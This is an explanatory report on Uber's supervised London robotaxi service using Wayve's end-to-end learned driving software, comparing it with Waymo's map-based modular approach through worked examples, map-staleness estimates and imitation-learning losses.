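# Wayve's learned driving system in Uber's London robotaxis

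## What Uber and Wayve launched in London

On 3 September 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber began offering Londoners trips in robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software. The British company Wayve makes the software, called the Wayve AI Driver. It steers, accelerates and brakes a small fleet of electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es while a licensed human driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. London is the first city where Wayve's technology carries commercial passengers, according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026). It is Uber's second European city with robotaxis, after Zagreb, according to Sandle's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026).

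Wayve trains one neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples, to turn data from a car's sensors into a driving path. Most robotaxi companies instead split the job among separate programs and rely on a detailed map of the city.

### Ordering a ride

A rider who requests an UberX (the standard service), Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be matched with a Wayve car, but can't request one specifically. The ride costs nothing extra and the app shows the fare beforehand, according to Wayve's launch release (2026). The rider can accept the match or switch to an ordinary car at any point before the Wayve car arrives. Riders can raise their chances of getting a Wayve car with a setting in the app, and over 140,000 people had signed up by launch day, according to Uber (2026).

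When the car arrives, the rider unlocks the doors and starts the trip from their phone. A screen in the cabin, available in 64 languages, shows the car's planned path (Leggett, *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*, 2026). Trips can run anywhere in London except to and from the airports.

Every one of these trips is supervised, meaning that the software drives while a human in the driver's seat watches and can take control. Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the same category as any other Uber, and the licence requires a qualified driver to sit in the driver's seat and stay legally responsible, as Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Headlines that called the cars driverless were therefore wrong. Neither company has set a date for removing the driver, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber,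 Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*.

The driver's presence also makes it harder to judge the software from the service's results. A supervised ride may end safely because the software drove well or because the human caught a mistake, and a count of safe trips includes both. Counting interventions, the moments when the human takes control, comes closer to measuring the software alone, though a cautious driver will step in more often than a relaxed one in the same traffic.

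### How many cars

Published figures for the fleet differ but don't contradict each other. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to transport committee chair Caroline Russell in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) also reported 15 cars, while Sandle wrote "fewer than 20". A week after the launch, Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (2026) put the number on the app at 12.

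The fleet had at most 15 cars, and 12 were in service at the start. Both figures are consistent with "fewer than 20". In their launch statements, the companies described the fleet only as "a small number of vehicles". The other three cars may have been spares or still in preparation, but this is a guess.

Either way, the service is tiny. Kersley compares the 12 cars with the 45,000 other licensed drivers on the app, which works out to one Wayve car for every 3,750 drivers. If all 15 permitted cars ran every day and each completed 20 trips a day, a fairly generous assumption, they would complete about 110,000 trips in the trial year. That is fewer than the number of people who had signed up before the trial began.

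No larger figure for London had come out by early December 2026. Uber announced in November that it would have more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), but that target covers its whole network, with no separate figure for London. Uber and Wayve have said that growth in the city depends on rider demand, readiness and regulation. Going past 15 would presumably require another decision by TfL.

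### Who does what, and who owns the cars

Wayve supplies the driving. Uber supplies the customers, the app and the design of the cabin screens, and it also holds the operator's licence under which the trips take place. London's private hire rules demand three licences from the same authority, for the operator, the driver and the vehicle, an arrangement the companies call a "triple-lock" in TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL*. (The headline is a slip. TfL licensed Wayve's vehicles, and the operator's licence was one that Uber already had.)

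Sources disagree about who owns and operates the cars. In their August announcement, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Wayve & Uber Can Now Deploy Robotaxis in London* (2026), the companies referred to "Wayve's vehicles". The Next Web reported that Wayve was running up to 15 Mustangs itself, while Radio X reported that Uber was operating them. When Wayve announced new funding in February 2026, the plan was that Uber "will own and operate the fleet", according to *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* from Balderton, a venture capital firm that invests in Wayve.

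The two accounts are consistent if the February plan concerns later cars. That plan refers to vehicles that carmakers build for driverless operation, whereas the Mach-Es are standard Fords that Wayve modified. TfL had experts assess the modifications before it licensed the cars. Wayve probably owns the London Mach-Es, and Uber's ownership probably begins with models such as the Nissan Leaf, which the companies plan to introduce in Tokyo and then in London. The announcements do not confirm this.

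Wayve wants to sell software that works in any manufacturer's car with any reasonable set of sensors. Its own engineers fitted out the dozen vehicles in the launch, which slightly limits what the launch can prove. Good results in those vehicles would not automatically carry over to cars off a production line.

### Wayve before the launch

Amar Shah and Alex Kendall, two doctoral students in machine learning, founded Wayve in Cambridge in 2017. Uber said in its launch statement that Wayve was founded in London, but the company moved there in 2019. Shah left in 2020, and Kendall has been chief executive since. Wayve says it has tested on London's roads since 2018. Uber bought a stake in 2024 as part of a deal to bring cars with Wayve's software onto its app, and in June 2025 Wayve and Uber (2025) announced a plan for public-road trials of "fully autonomous vehicles" in London. In February 2026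 Wayve closed a $1.2 billion funding round that valued it at $8.6 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis took part, and Uber promised more money as the robotaxi work reaches set milestones, bringing the total to $1.5 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Wayve as the UK Self-Driving Firm Secures US$1.5 Billion* (2026). TfL licensed the London cars that August. The two companies now talk of twelve markets worldwide, with Tokyo next.

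Uber therefore owns part of the company whose software it is putting on the road. Its statements about the software are not independent, though that is no reason to disbelieve them.

### Some terms

The June 2025 plan promised trials at "Level 4" on the scale from 0 to 5 that engineers use to grade driving automation. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within a defined area and set of conditions, such as one city in any weather except snow, but it need not work outside those limits. Wayve is aiming for Level 4, but a service that depends on a driver ready to take over has not reached it in practice. A Greater London Authority paper notes that Britain's transport department has replaced the numbered levels with definitions from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The companies and most of the press still use the numbered levels.

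The other terms are easiest to understand with an example. A car comes up behind a parked delivery van on a narrow two-way street while a cyclist approaches from the other direction.

A modular stack divides driving among separate pieces of software. One locates the car, another detects the van and the cyclist in the sensor data, a third predicts where the cyclist will be in a few seconds, a fourth plans a path around the van, and a fifth turns that path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect what each piece passes to the next, so when the car does something odd, they have a fair chance of finding out which piece failed.

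The first of those jobs usually relies on a high-definition (HD) map, which is accurate to centimetres and stores the lanes, kerbs, signals and traffic rules. The company has to make the map before the car drives in an area and keep it up to date afterwards. Many such cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and match its readings against the map to find their position. A navigation map, the kind used in an ordinary sat-nav, is much less detailed. It is good enough for planning a left turn at the next lights, but it can't show which lane the car is in.

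End-to-end learning replaces the separate stages with one neural network, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or direct control of the car. Nobody writes an instruction for passing parked vans. If the training has worked, the network produces a sensible manoeuvre because it has learned from many examples of driving, some of them involving vans and cyclists. The drawback is that engineers no longer have labelled stages at which to check the work.

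Uber's launch statement describes the Wayve AI Driver as working "without relying on traditional HD maps or hand-coded rules". A system could fit that description and still contain a few such rules. TaxiPoint summarises the company's position even more loosely, writing that the system does not rely "primarily" on them.

### What there is to find out

Kendall's case for the learned design, as he told Fortune (2026), is that every drive brings something new, so a car cannot depend on having been told what to do in each situation. This is a fair criticism of hand-written rules, but it does not show that a learned system will cope, because its training examples are also finite and the car will sooner or later meet something unlike any of them. The disagreement is over which design handles those situations better, and how anyone could know in advance.

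Kendall calls London "one of the most complex driving environments in the world", a description that also promotes his company's ability to drive there. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, says in the university's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments* that technology tested elsewhere cannot be assumed to be ready for London. He sees the safety evidence that the supervised stage can generate as its immediate value.

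Good driving in London would also need careful interpretation, because Wayve has trained its software specifically on the city's roads since 2018. It would be evidence that a learned system can handle a hard city with narrow streets and crowded junctions. It would be weaker evidence that the software can move to a new city without anyone mapping it first, and much of Wayve's commercial promise rests on that claim. Results from cities that contributed little or nothing to the training would be a better test of it.

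## How a map-based robotaxi drives

People must do a lot of work before a car with a classic modular stack can carry passengers. The main example is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now operates in 13 areas of the United States. Its current software has changed considerably from the classic design, but that design is easier to understand, and much of the argument about maps and learning still refers to it.

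### Making the map

Waymo's staff first drive cars with lidar down every street in a new area to record the surroundings in three dimensions (Waymo, 2020). The company then turns the recording into a map of lane lines, speed limits, signals, stop signs and crossings, and tests it before sending it to the fleet. In May 2025, Waymo sent a few robotaxis with human drivers to map streets in Boston, according to The Robot Report.

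Waymo's map includes some local traffic rules. In San Francisco, it marks the "Safety Zones" where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. Drivers there generally may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped beside one of these zones. The map also records which dropped kerbs lead to real driveways, because a car might come out of those.

People in the industry usually call a map "high-definition" if it is accurate to 10–20 cm, but no international body has set a standard (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*). The paper describes one scheme that sorts information by how fast it changes: lanes and signals over days or longer, roadworks over hours, badly parked vehicles over minutes, and moving traffic over seconds. A survey captures only the slowest of these, so the surveyed map will never show the delivery van in the example below.

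### A van and a cyclist, step by step

We can add invented numbers to the earlier example of the parked van and the oncoming cyclist. The street is 6 metres wide between kerbs. The van is 2 metres wide and parked at the left kerb, 30 metres ahead of the robotaxi. The cyclist is 70 metres ahead of the robotaxi. The robotaxi and the cyclist are both travelling at 5 metres per second, about 11 mph.

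The software first has to locate the car. Satellite positioning can be several metres out, which on this street could place the car on the wrong side of the road or inside a house. The software therefore uses the satellite position only as a first guess, then shifts and turns the latest lidar scan until the walls, kerbs and lamp posts line up with those on the map. In symbols, it looks for the position and heading T that minimise Σ d(T(pᵢ), M)², where the pᵢ are the lidar points and d is the distance from a point to the nearest surface in the map M. Points from the van match nothing on the map, so the software has to discount them. Waymo locates its cars by matching its maps with live sensor data in this way. The software then passes the other modules a position accurate to a few centimetres, a heading and an estimate of the error.

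The perception module turns camera images, lidar points and radar signals into a list of objects, each with a type, size, position and speed. Tracking software matches each list to the previous one, so that it can recognise a cyclist as the same one it detected a tenth of a second ago. The next module might receive "van, stationary for four seconds" and "cyclist, 70 metres, approaching at 5 metres per second". It is hard to tell from this whether the van has parked, because a van in a queue also stands still. If the car pulls out to pass a queue, it will soon be stuck on the wrong side of the road. The map helps a little, since a traffic light just beyond the van makes a queue more likely.

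The prediction module takes the object list and the map, and returns possible futures with a probability for each. It might give an 85% chance that the cyclist rides straight on, a 10% chance that he slows down to let the car through, and a 5% chance that he turns into a side street. The side street is on the map, so the software can allow for the turn even if the van hides the opening. If the car and the cyclist both keep going, they will meet after seven seconds, right beside the van.

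The planning module generates candidate paths, throws out any that break a fixed rule and scores the rest. Suppose one rule requires a metre of clearance from a cyclist. A car 2 metres wide that passes half a metre from the van leaves 1.5 metres of road. A cyclist riding half a metre from the far kerb takes up about 1.2 metres of that, including the space by the kerb. That leaves 30 cm between car and cyclist, so the planner rejects passing now.

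Two candidates remain. The car can drive up to the van, stop and set off again once the cyclist has gone by. Or it can slow to 2 metres per second straight away and meet the cyclist ten seconds later, still 10 metres short of the van. A very simple scoring formula would be:

cost = a × seconds lost + b × discomfort

Each option loses about six seconds. Stopping and restarting is less comfortable, so slowing down early has the lower cost.

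Engineers choose the weights a and b and write the rules. To get round the van, the car must cross onto the other side of the road. If the rules banned that absolutely, the car would wait until the van driver came back. British law lets a driver cross even a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle when the way is clear, so engineers have to write in that exception too.

The planner sends the control module a path with the car's intended position at each moment over the next few seconds. The control module compares this with the car's actual position and speed, and uses the steering, motor and brakes to correct any difference. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data, because the situation may have changed if, for example, a cyclist has stopped. Waymo's cars do all this on board, using a computer built as two units so that one can take over if the other fails, according to Waymo's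 *A look under our trunk* (2026).

### What the map provides and what it costs

The map covers road that the sensors can't reach, more than 200 metres away or round a corner. The software can also check its perception against the map. Waymo's guide gives the example of a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street. The cameras and lidar detect the car, and the map shows that traffic should only go the other way. Similarly, if the map shows a stop sign on a side road and a car there is going too fast to stop, the robotaxi can brake before the other car reaches the junction.

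People still do much of the work on these maps. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes staff marking road geometry by hand to the centimetre and then checking it. It also calls reliable detection of every later change an open problem. Wijaya and colleagues add that survey vehicles are very expensive, which limits how much road a company can cover and how often. Ordinary cars could collect updates more cheaply, but with worse sensors. Waymo partly avoids this trade-off because its taxis carry good sensors and drive the same streets all day.

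Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public education site, explains that the map also limits the service to zones that Waymo's mapping team has surveyed. Outside those zones, a car that depends on the map has nothing to match its lidar readings against.

The need to survey each city evidently doesn't stop a company with Waymo's money from expanding quickly. In November 2025 Waymo began driverless operation in Miami and said that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes such launches as routine. A smaller company might find the cost of surveying harder to bear.

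### How fast a map goes out of date

In *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays used data from the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company, to measure how often streets change. They divided six American cities into 30-metre squares and counted those where the lane layout or a pedestrian crossing changed within five months. The share ranged from 0.07% in Palo Alto to 0.68% in Pittsburgh.

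These rates allow a rough estimate of how much of a map is out of date at any time. If changes arrive at a steady rate r and the company updates the whole map perfectly at a fixed interval T, the stale share climbs from zero to about rT before each update and averages rT/2. For Pittsburgh, r is 0.68% divided by five, or 0.136% a month. A 5 km trip crosses about 167 squares.

| Time between updates | Average share out of date, Pittsburgh rate | Average share out of date, Palo Alto rate | Stale squares per 5 km trip, Pittsburgh rate |
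|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.8% | 0.08% | 1.4 |
| One month | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.11 (one in 9 trips) |
| One day | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 0.004 (one in about 260 trips) |

The trip figures are also based on the assumption that changes are scattered evenly. Repainted lanes often run for tens or hundreds of metres, so fewer trips than estimated would meet a change, and those that did would cross several stale squares in a row. At the Pittsburgh rate, even with daily updates, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would cross about 40 stale squares a day.

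The mapmaker TomTom reports a much higher rate, with 15% of roads changing in some way each year, according to *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018). If a map were updated once a year, 7% or 8% of its roads would be out of date on average. TomTom's figure covers whole roads and every sort of change, so it doesn't contradict the one for small squares. Neither rate is specific to London.

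Lambert and Hays left temporary changes, such as cones, barriers and closed lanes, out of their study, though these are far more common in cities than permanent ones. They argue that the car's object detection should handle the temporary ones. If they are right, frequent map updates can nearly solve the problem of repainted lanes but do little about roadworks that began that morning.

### When the street no longer matches

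Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the stored map. According to the 2020 guide, a car that finds a difference can take another route and report it to the operations centre and the other cars. If the change is permanent, Waymo updates the map, sometimes after a person has checked it.

Lambert and Hays warn that a system that treats an outdated map as fact may make "confident but incorrect assumptions". Waymo now treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That should allow the car to follow its cameras when a lane line on the map is out of date, and it leaves more of the car's computing power for new things, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

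A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 created a different mismatch, because the traffic lights were in their usual places but dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human before proceeding. So many requests came in at once that there were too few people to answer them promptly, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

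Waymo's cars handled freeway roadworks worse. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. In the report, Waymo attributed the errors to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zones and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, and did not mention the map.

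Waymo updated the software, added measures to better identify planned roadworks, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November three of its cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide, as reported in Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026). It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas.

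Even a system with a detailed map and lidar has to recognise cones and closure signs as it meets them, and Waymo's system repeatedly failed to. Nothing here shows that an old map misled the cars. The road authority does know about planned works beforehand, so a company could mark those on the map. Waymo's June measures may have been an attempt to do something like that.

### How much of Waymo's system is learned

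Early versions of the stack even had a separate module for reading traffic lights. Waymo now calls this approach "modular spaghetti" and says it has merged such modules into fewer, larger models.

One example is MotionLM, a 2023 prediction model that Vanhoucke described in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk for Waymo. It treats each small movement by a road user as a word in a sentence and predicts the next words for several road users together. It can therefore represent a cyclist who slows down because the car has started to pull out, which is harder for software that predicts each road user separately. Performance improved with larger models and more data.

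By December 2025, most stages of the chain used machine learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "foundation model", a large general model that the company adapts to several tasks. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Both parts feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's path and produces HD maps. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

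Training can adjust all these parts together, so an error in the final path can lead to changes in the parts that process the sensor data. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can carry more detail than a label such as "cyclist". They also produce objects and lane layouts in a form that engineers and other software can check. A separate validation layer, which also uses AI according to Waymo's 2026 account, then tests each proposed path against the limits of physics and traffic law, and can block it. In the street with the van, this layer is supposed to stop the car from squeezing past the cyclist if the learned model proposes it.

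Waymo's training comes close to the definition of end-to-end learning, and a learned model helps to draw its maps, so it is outdated to describe the choice as maps and rules against learning. The wider field is moving in a similar direction. *RTMap* (2025) describes a shift towards cars that build detailed maps as they drive, and proposes combining those maps with a stored one. Waymo has kept three parts of the older design: the map made in advance, the intermediate results that engineers can inspect and an independent check on the path.

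Its researchers also work on designs without most of these. EMMA, one of their experimental models, uses Gemini to detect objects, interpret the road and plan a path within a single language-based system. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 clips of rare situations for training and testing end-to-end models. Each clip contains views from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, but no lidar data or HD map.

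Waymo has so far decided not to use a pure end-to-end system in its taxis. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. His judgment deserves some weight because Waymo has experience with both approaches. As Axios points out, the position also suits the company with the longest head start. Waymo's blog post includes no test results comparing the approaches, so outsiders can't tell how far short the end-to-end systems fell, or whether newer ones still would.

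## How Wayve's system drives

Wayve trains one network to do most of what Waymo's chain of modules does. Wayve has published much less than Waymo about how its software works, so anyone tracing a decision through it has to fill some gaps by assuming it follows common practice for such networks. The software running in London may differ.

### What the London cars carry

In an August 2026 statement quoted by CleanTechnica, the companies said that the London cars have "surround cameras and radar". Wayve's launch release mentions only "surround sensors". Curry (2026) gave a different account in June, writing in *Uber's London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* that Wayve, like Waymo, was "currently mapping the city" with radar, lidar and cameras.

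The August statement is the better source because it describes the cars that TfL licensed. Curry wrote about dozens of cars driving around London, but the licensed fleet has at most 15. He may have assumed that Wayve prepares for a city as Waymo does, or he may have seen Wayve cars collecting training data, which look much like mapping cars from the pavement. In Sequoia Capital's autumn 2025 interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said that the car he had just demonstrated used only cameras, but that others Wayve works on with partners have radar and lidar.

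In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes a similar Mach-E, a test car he rode in near Stuttgart that December. Its cameras covered every direction, and several faced forward with overlapping views. It had radar mainly at the front and no lidar. In the same month, Day (2025) contrasted Wayve's London Mach-Es with the lidar-heavy cars of many American firms. The cars in Uber's service therefore almost certainly drive without lidar. Their number of radars is less clear, since "surround" in the August statement may apply only to the cameras. Dickmann, an outside engineer who has spent two decades on automotive radar, found the radar on the test car sparse. Side and rear units were an option for later versions.

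The computer in Dickmann's car was a compact rack of Nvidia graphics processors under the boot floor. Wayve calls this hardware its second generation, and had already announced a third, built on Nvidia's Drive Thor computer (Awan, 2025, *Wayve Gen 3 robot vehicle platform to be built on Nvidia Drive*). Neither company has said which generation the London cars use. The second is more likely, because a Mach-E still carried it nine months before the launch.

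Wayve says its sensor hardware costs $1,000 to $2,000 per car, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. Outside estimates for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars start at around $30,000. The two figures probably don't cover the same things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### The van and the cyclist again

The street is the same as before, with the 2-metre-wide van parked 30 metres ahead of the car and the cyclist 70 metres ahead. The car and the cyclist are again moving towards each other, each at 5 metres per second.

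The network needs recent sensor data, the car's own speed and a route, which here might be no more than "straight on for 400 metres". Images make up by far the largest part of this input. Eight cameras with two million pixels each and three colour values per pixel would produce 48 million numbers for a single moment. Consistent with that, Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says the model has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second. At that rate, this car would travel half a metre between updates. Kendall gave MPs a higher rate in the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), saying that the cars observed their surroundings more than 20 times a second.

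The network has to infer distance, because a camera doesn't measure it. If one forward camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a cyclist 1.8 metres tall is about 47 pixels high at 70 metres, and 55 pixels high a second later at 60 metres. A network that compares successive images can learn that this increase in size means the cyclist is getting closer. Radar measures the closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal. It is less help with the van, because a stationary van is hard to separate from the walls and lamp posts around it.

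The network's layers turn all this into embeddings, the long lists of numbers that also pass between the parts of Waymo's newer system. Those numbers must somehow represent the van, the gap and the cyclist, because the path the network produces depends on them, but no engineer chose how. In a modular stack, the planner gets information about a van's open back doors only if engineers included doors in the object list. The learned network can use the doors, the hazard lights or a driver walking off with a parcel if those clues helped it predict human driving during training. It is hard to tell from outside whether it does.

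Kendall told the same committee about a ride near Highbury Corner in which a bus driver waved an arm out of the window and the Wayve car slowed to let the bus pull out. When asked whether the car could tell what the wave meant, he said yes. He may be right, but a bus that is about to pull out usually also indicates and turns its front wheels, and the car could have slowed in response to those cues alone.

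According to Shirouzu, in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation as it unfolds, which is more readable than a path alone, and identifies safe paths through it. In the street with the van, the map would presumably mark the strip beside the van as unsafe until the cyclist has passed. Producing such a map would make Wayve's system similar to the designs that Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, call modular end-to-end. These designs keep intermediate results for perception or prediction inside the network and train everything together towards one goal. The earliest learned driving systems had no such results and went straight from image to steering. Wayve has not published an example of its safety map, so outsiders can't judge how much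 it would help an engineer explain a mistake.

The network outputs a planned path, which the rider can watch on the cabin screen. If the network slows the car steadily from 5 to 2 metres per second over three seconds and then holds that speed, the path would put the car 4.5, 8, 10.5 and 12.5 metres ahead at the end of each of the next four seconds, with no movement to the side. If the car continues at that speed, it will meet the cyclist after a little over nine seconds, about 7 metres short of the van. The car's controllers turn the path into steering, braking and power, much as they do in a modular stack. A controller can correct for a slippery road or a slow brake, but it will follow the path even if the path is bad. The network produces a new path from new images before the car has gone far.

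The modular planner produced nearly the same manoeuvre because a rule required a metre of clearance from the cyclist. The learned network may contain no such number. It tends to leave the same gap as the drivers in its training data, so if many of them squeezed past cyclists, it can learn to do the same. Wayve can choose which drivers the network copies. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the human data shows where helpful assertiveness turns into aggression, and that his team "can draw a clean line there".

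Dickmann saw the real car handle a similar situation. On a narrow old-town street in Leonberg, with parked cars on a left-hand bend and a delivery van coming the other way, the car slowed early, kept to the right and got round without touching the kerb or making the van brake hard. He was Wayve's guest on one dry morning with no low sun, and he lists heavy rain, snow and glare as open questions for a system that relies heavily on cameras. His account shows that the network can produce such a manoeuvre, but not how often it fails to.

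### What "no HD maps" leaves in

Kendall told the House of Commons Transport Committee that Wayve's cars follow "a sat-nav instruction" and rely on high-level navigation maps. The cars have no HD map, so they have to work out from their sensors where the lanes run and who has priority.

Errors therefore have different effects in the two kinds of map. If an HD map puts a lane line half a metre from its true position, a car that relies on the map may drive half a metre off. An error in a navigation map might send the car towards a street that the council closed last week. The car then has to notice the no-entry sign and continue past the street, and Kendall said it should be able to make that kind of decision by itself. Navigation maps often include speed limits and banned turns as well. Wayve has not said whether its London cars take any of these from the map or read them all from signs, and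 either would be consistent with "no HD maps".

The phrase also leaves room for knowledge of particular places. Wayve has trained on London's streets since 2018, and a large network that has seen an awkward junction hundreds of times can learn what drivers do there, including things that no sign shows. The network stores this information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the junction changes, a mapmaker can correct one entry in an HD map and send it to the fleet that afternoon, but nobody can look up the junction in a network's weights. Wayve has to rely on the network to follow what the cameras show over what it learned, or retrain it.

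Curry's word "mapping" was partly accurate if it referred to cars gathering this sort of data. Waymo and Wayve both send cars around a city before carrying passengers there, and both collect data that helps their cars drive on those streets. But Wayve's software can in principle drive on a street that none of its cars has visited, because it doesn't need a stored model of the street. Wayve could measure how much the London training helps by comparing the software's performance on streets inside and outside its training data, but it has published no such comparison for London.

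In August the companies also described Wayve's approach as moving beyond "geofenced domains", meaning areas that the software can't leave. Uber's service still doesn't allow trips to start or end at the airports. Nothing suggests that the driving software is the reason, and a licence or an agreement with an airport could easily explain the restriction.

### Where the training data comes from

Much of Wayve's data comes from its own chauffeurs and from the safety drivers in its test cars, according to Ingenia. More comes from Asda, Ocado and DPD delivery vans. Kendall also names dashcams and carmakers as sources. By February 2026 the data covered over 70 countries, according to the funding announcement that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published.

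Sources usually put the amount of data at "tens of petabytes". Ingenia compares this with the one petabyte thought to have gone into OpenAI's GPT-4, but the comparison means little because video takes up far more space than text. The figure also can't be converted into hours of driving without knowing how much Wayve compresses its video. Twelve two-megapixel cameras recording ten images a second produce about 2.6 terabytes an hour before compression, so 30 petabytes would hold fewer than 12,000 hours of driving. With fifty-to-one compression, it would hold more than half a million hours.

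Most of those hours are dull. A car following another car along a clear road teaches the network very little after the first few thousand examples, so companies try to pick out the recordings that will teach it most. Xu and colleagues sum up the common approach in a score for each scene *s*:

V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s) + w₃D(s)

R is how dangerous the scene is, U is how uncertain the current model's predictions are for it, and D is how far it differs from what is already in the training set. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A clip of a cyclist swerving round a van door would score highly on R, U and D at first. Once the model's predictions for such scenes become more certain, U drops and the clip loses some of its value, even though the scene is just as dangerous.

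Wayve has not said that it uses this formula, but Kendall describes a similar approach. His team's software groups recordings without human labels, looks for unusual ones and finds the situations that the current model handles badly. Those situations get more weight in the next round of training. For events that are too rare or dangerous to film, Wayve adds artificial video from GAIA, its generative world model.

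### Learning from human drivers

Wayve first trains one large base model, which it updates from month to month and shares across all its partners' vehicles. Kendall says this stage takes more than 99% of the cost, time and effort. Wayve then adapts the model to a particular car's sensors and computer in a shorter stage. The Mach-Es in London presumably run one of these adapted versions, so the software driving Uber's passengers should be closely related to the software Nissan plans to sell.

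The basic way to teach such a model to drive is imitation learning. In its simplest textbook form, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ, gᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and N is the number of recorded moments, indexed by i. For each moment, oᵢ is the sensor data, gᵢ the route instruction and aᵢ the path the human driver then took. The network, written π_θ, produces its own path from oᵢ and gᵢ. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between the two paths, added up over their points. Wayve has not disclosed its actual loss, and a modern system would almost certainly use something more elaborate.

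Suppose the human slowed for the cyclist and reached 4.5, 8, 10.5 and 12.5 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. An untrained network that continues at 5 metres per second predicts 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. Its loss for this moment is 0.5² + 2² + 4.5² + 7.5², or about 81. A network that brakes slightly late, at 4.6, 8.3, 11 and 13.2 metres, has a loss of 0.84. Training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss over millions of such moments.

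A weakness of this loss is that it measures only the size of an error in metres, not its consequences. The penalty for being half a metre too far along an empty road is the same as for being half a metre too close to a cyclist.

It also goes wrong when good drivers disagree. If the cyclist starts further back, at 100 metres, half of the drivers pass the van straight away and half wait behind it. After seven seconds, the drivers who went are alongside the van at 35 metres, with the middle of their cars 3.5 metres from the left kerb. The drivers who waited have stopped at 27 metres, with the middle of their cars 1.5 metres from the kerb. The squared loss is lowest when the network predicts the average of the two, which is 31 metres along and 2.5 metres from the kerb. A car 2 metres wide in that position overlaps the van by half a metre, so the network that best imitates the drivers on average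 hits the van.

The standard remedy is to have the network output a probability for each possible path. The loss then becomes

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, gᵢ)

where p_θ is the probability that the network gave to the path the human took. Now the network does best by putting half of its probability on passing, half on waiting and almost none in between. The software still has to pick one and stick to it, because a car that changes its mind ten times a second would creep out beside the van and stop there.

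Even with a well-chosen loss, a model can't learn what the recordings lack. Xu and colleagues point out that dangerous events are rare in human driving data, and that a model in use ends up in situations the human drivers never got into, where small errors can compound.

### Learning from mistakes

Two kinds of training go beyond copying. One uses interventions. If a London driver brakes because the car has started to pull out in front of a cyclist, the recording shows the network's bad path followed by the human's better one. Ordinary driving seldom provides such examples. The recording still needs checking, since the driver may have braked out of nerves when the car was about to stop anyway.

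Wayve worked this way from the beginning. According to Ingenia, the company's first demonstration was of a system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections. There is no public information on how much the corrections made during Uber's trips contribute to training.

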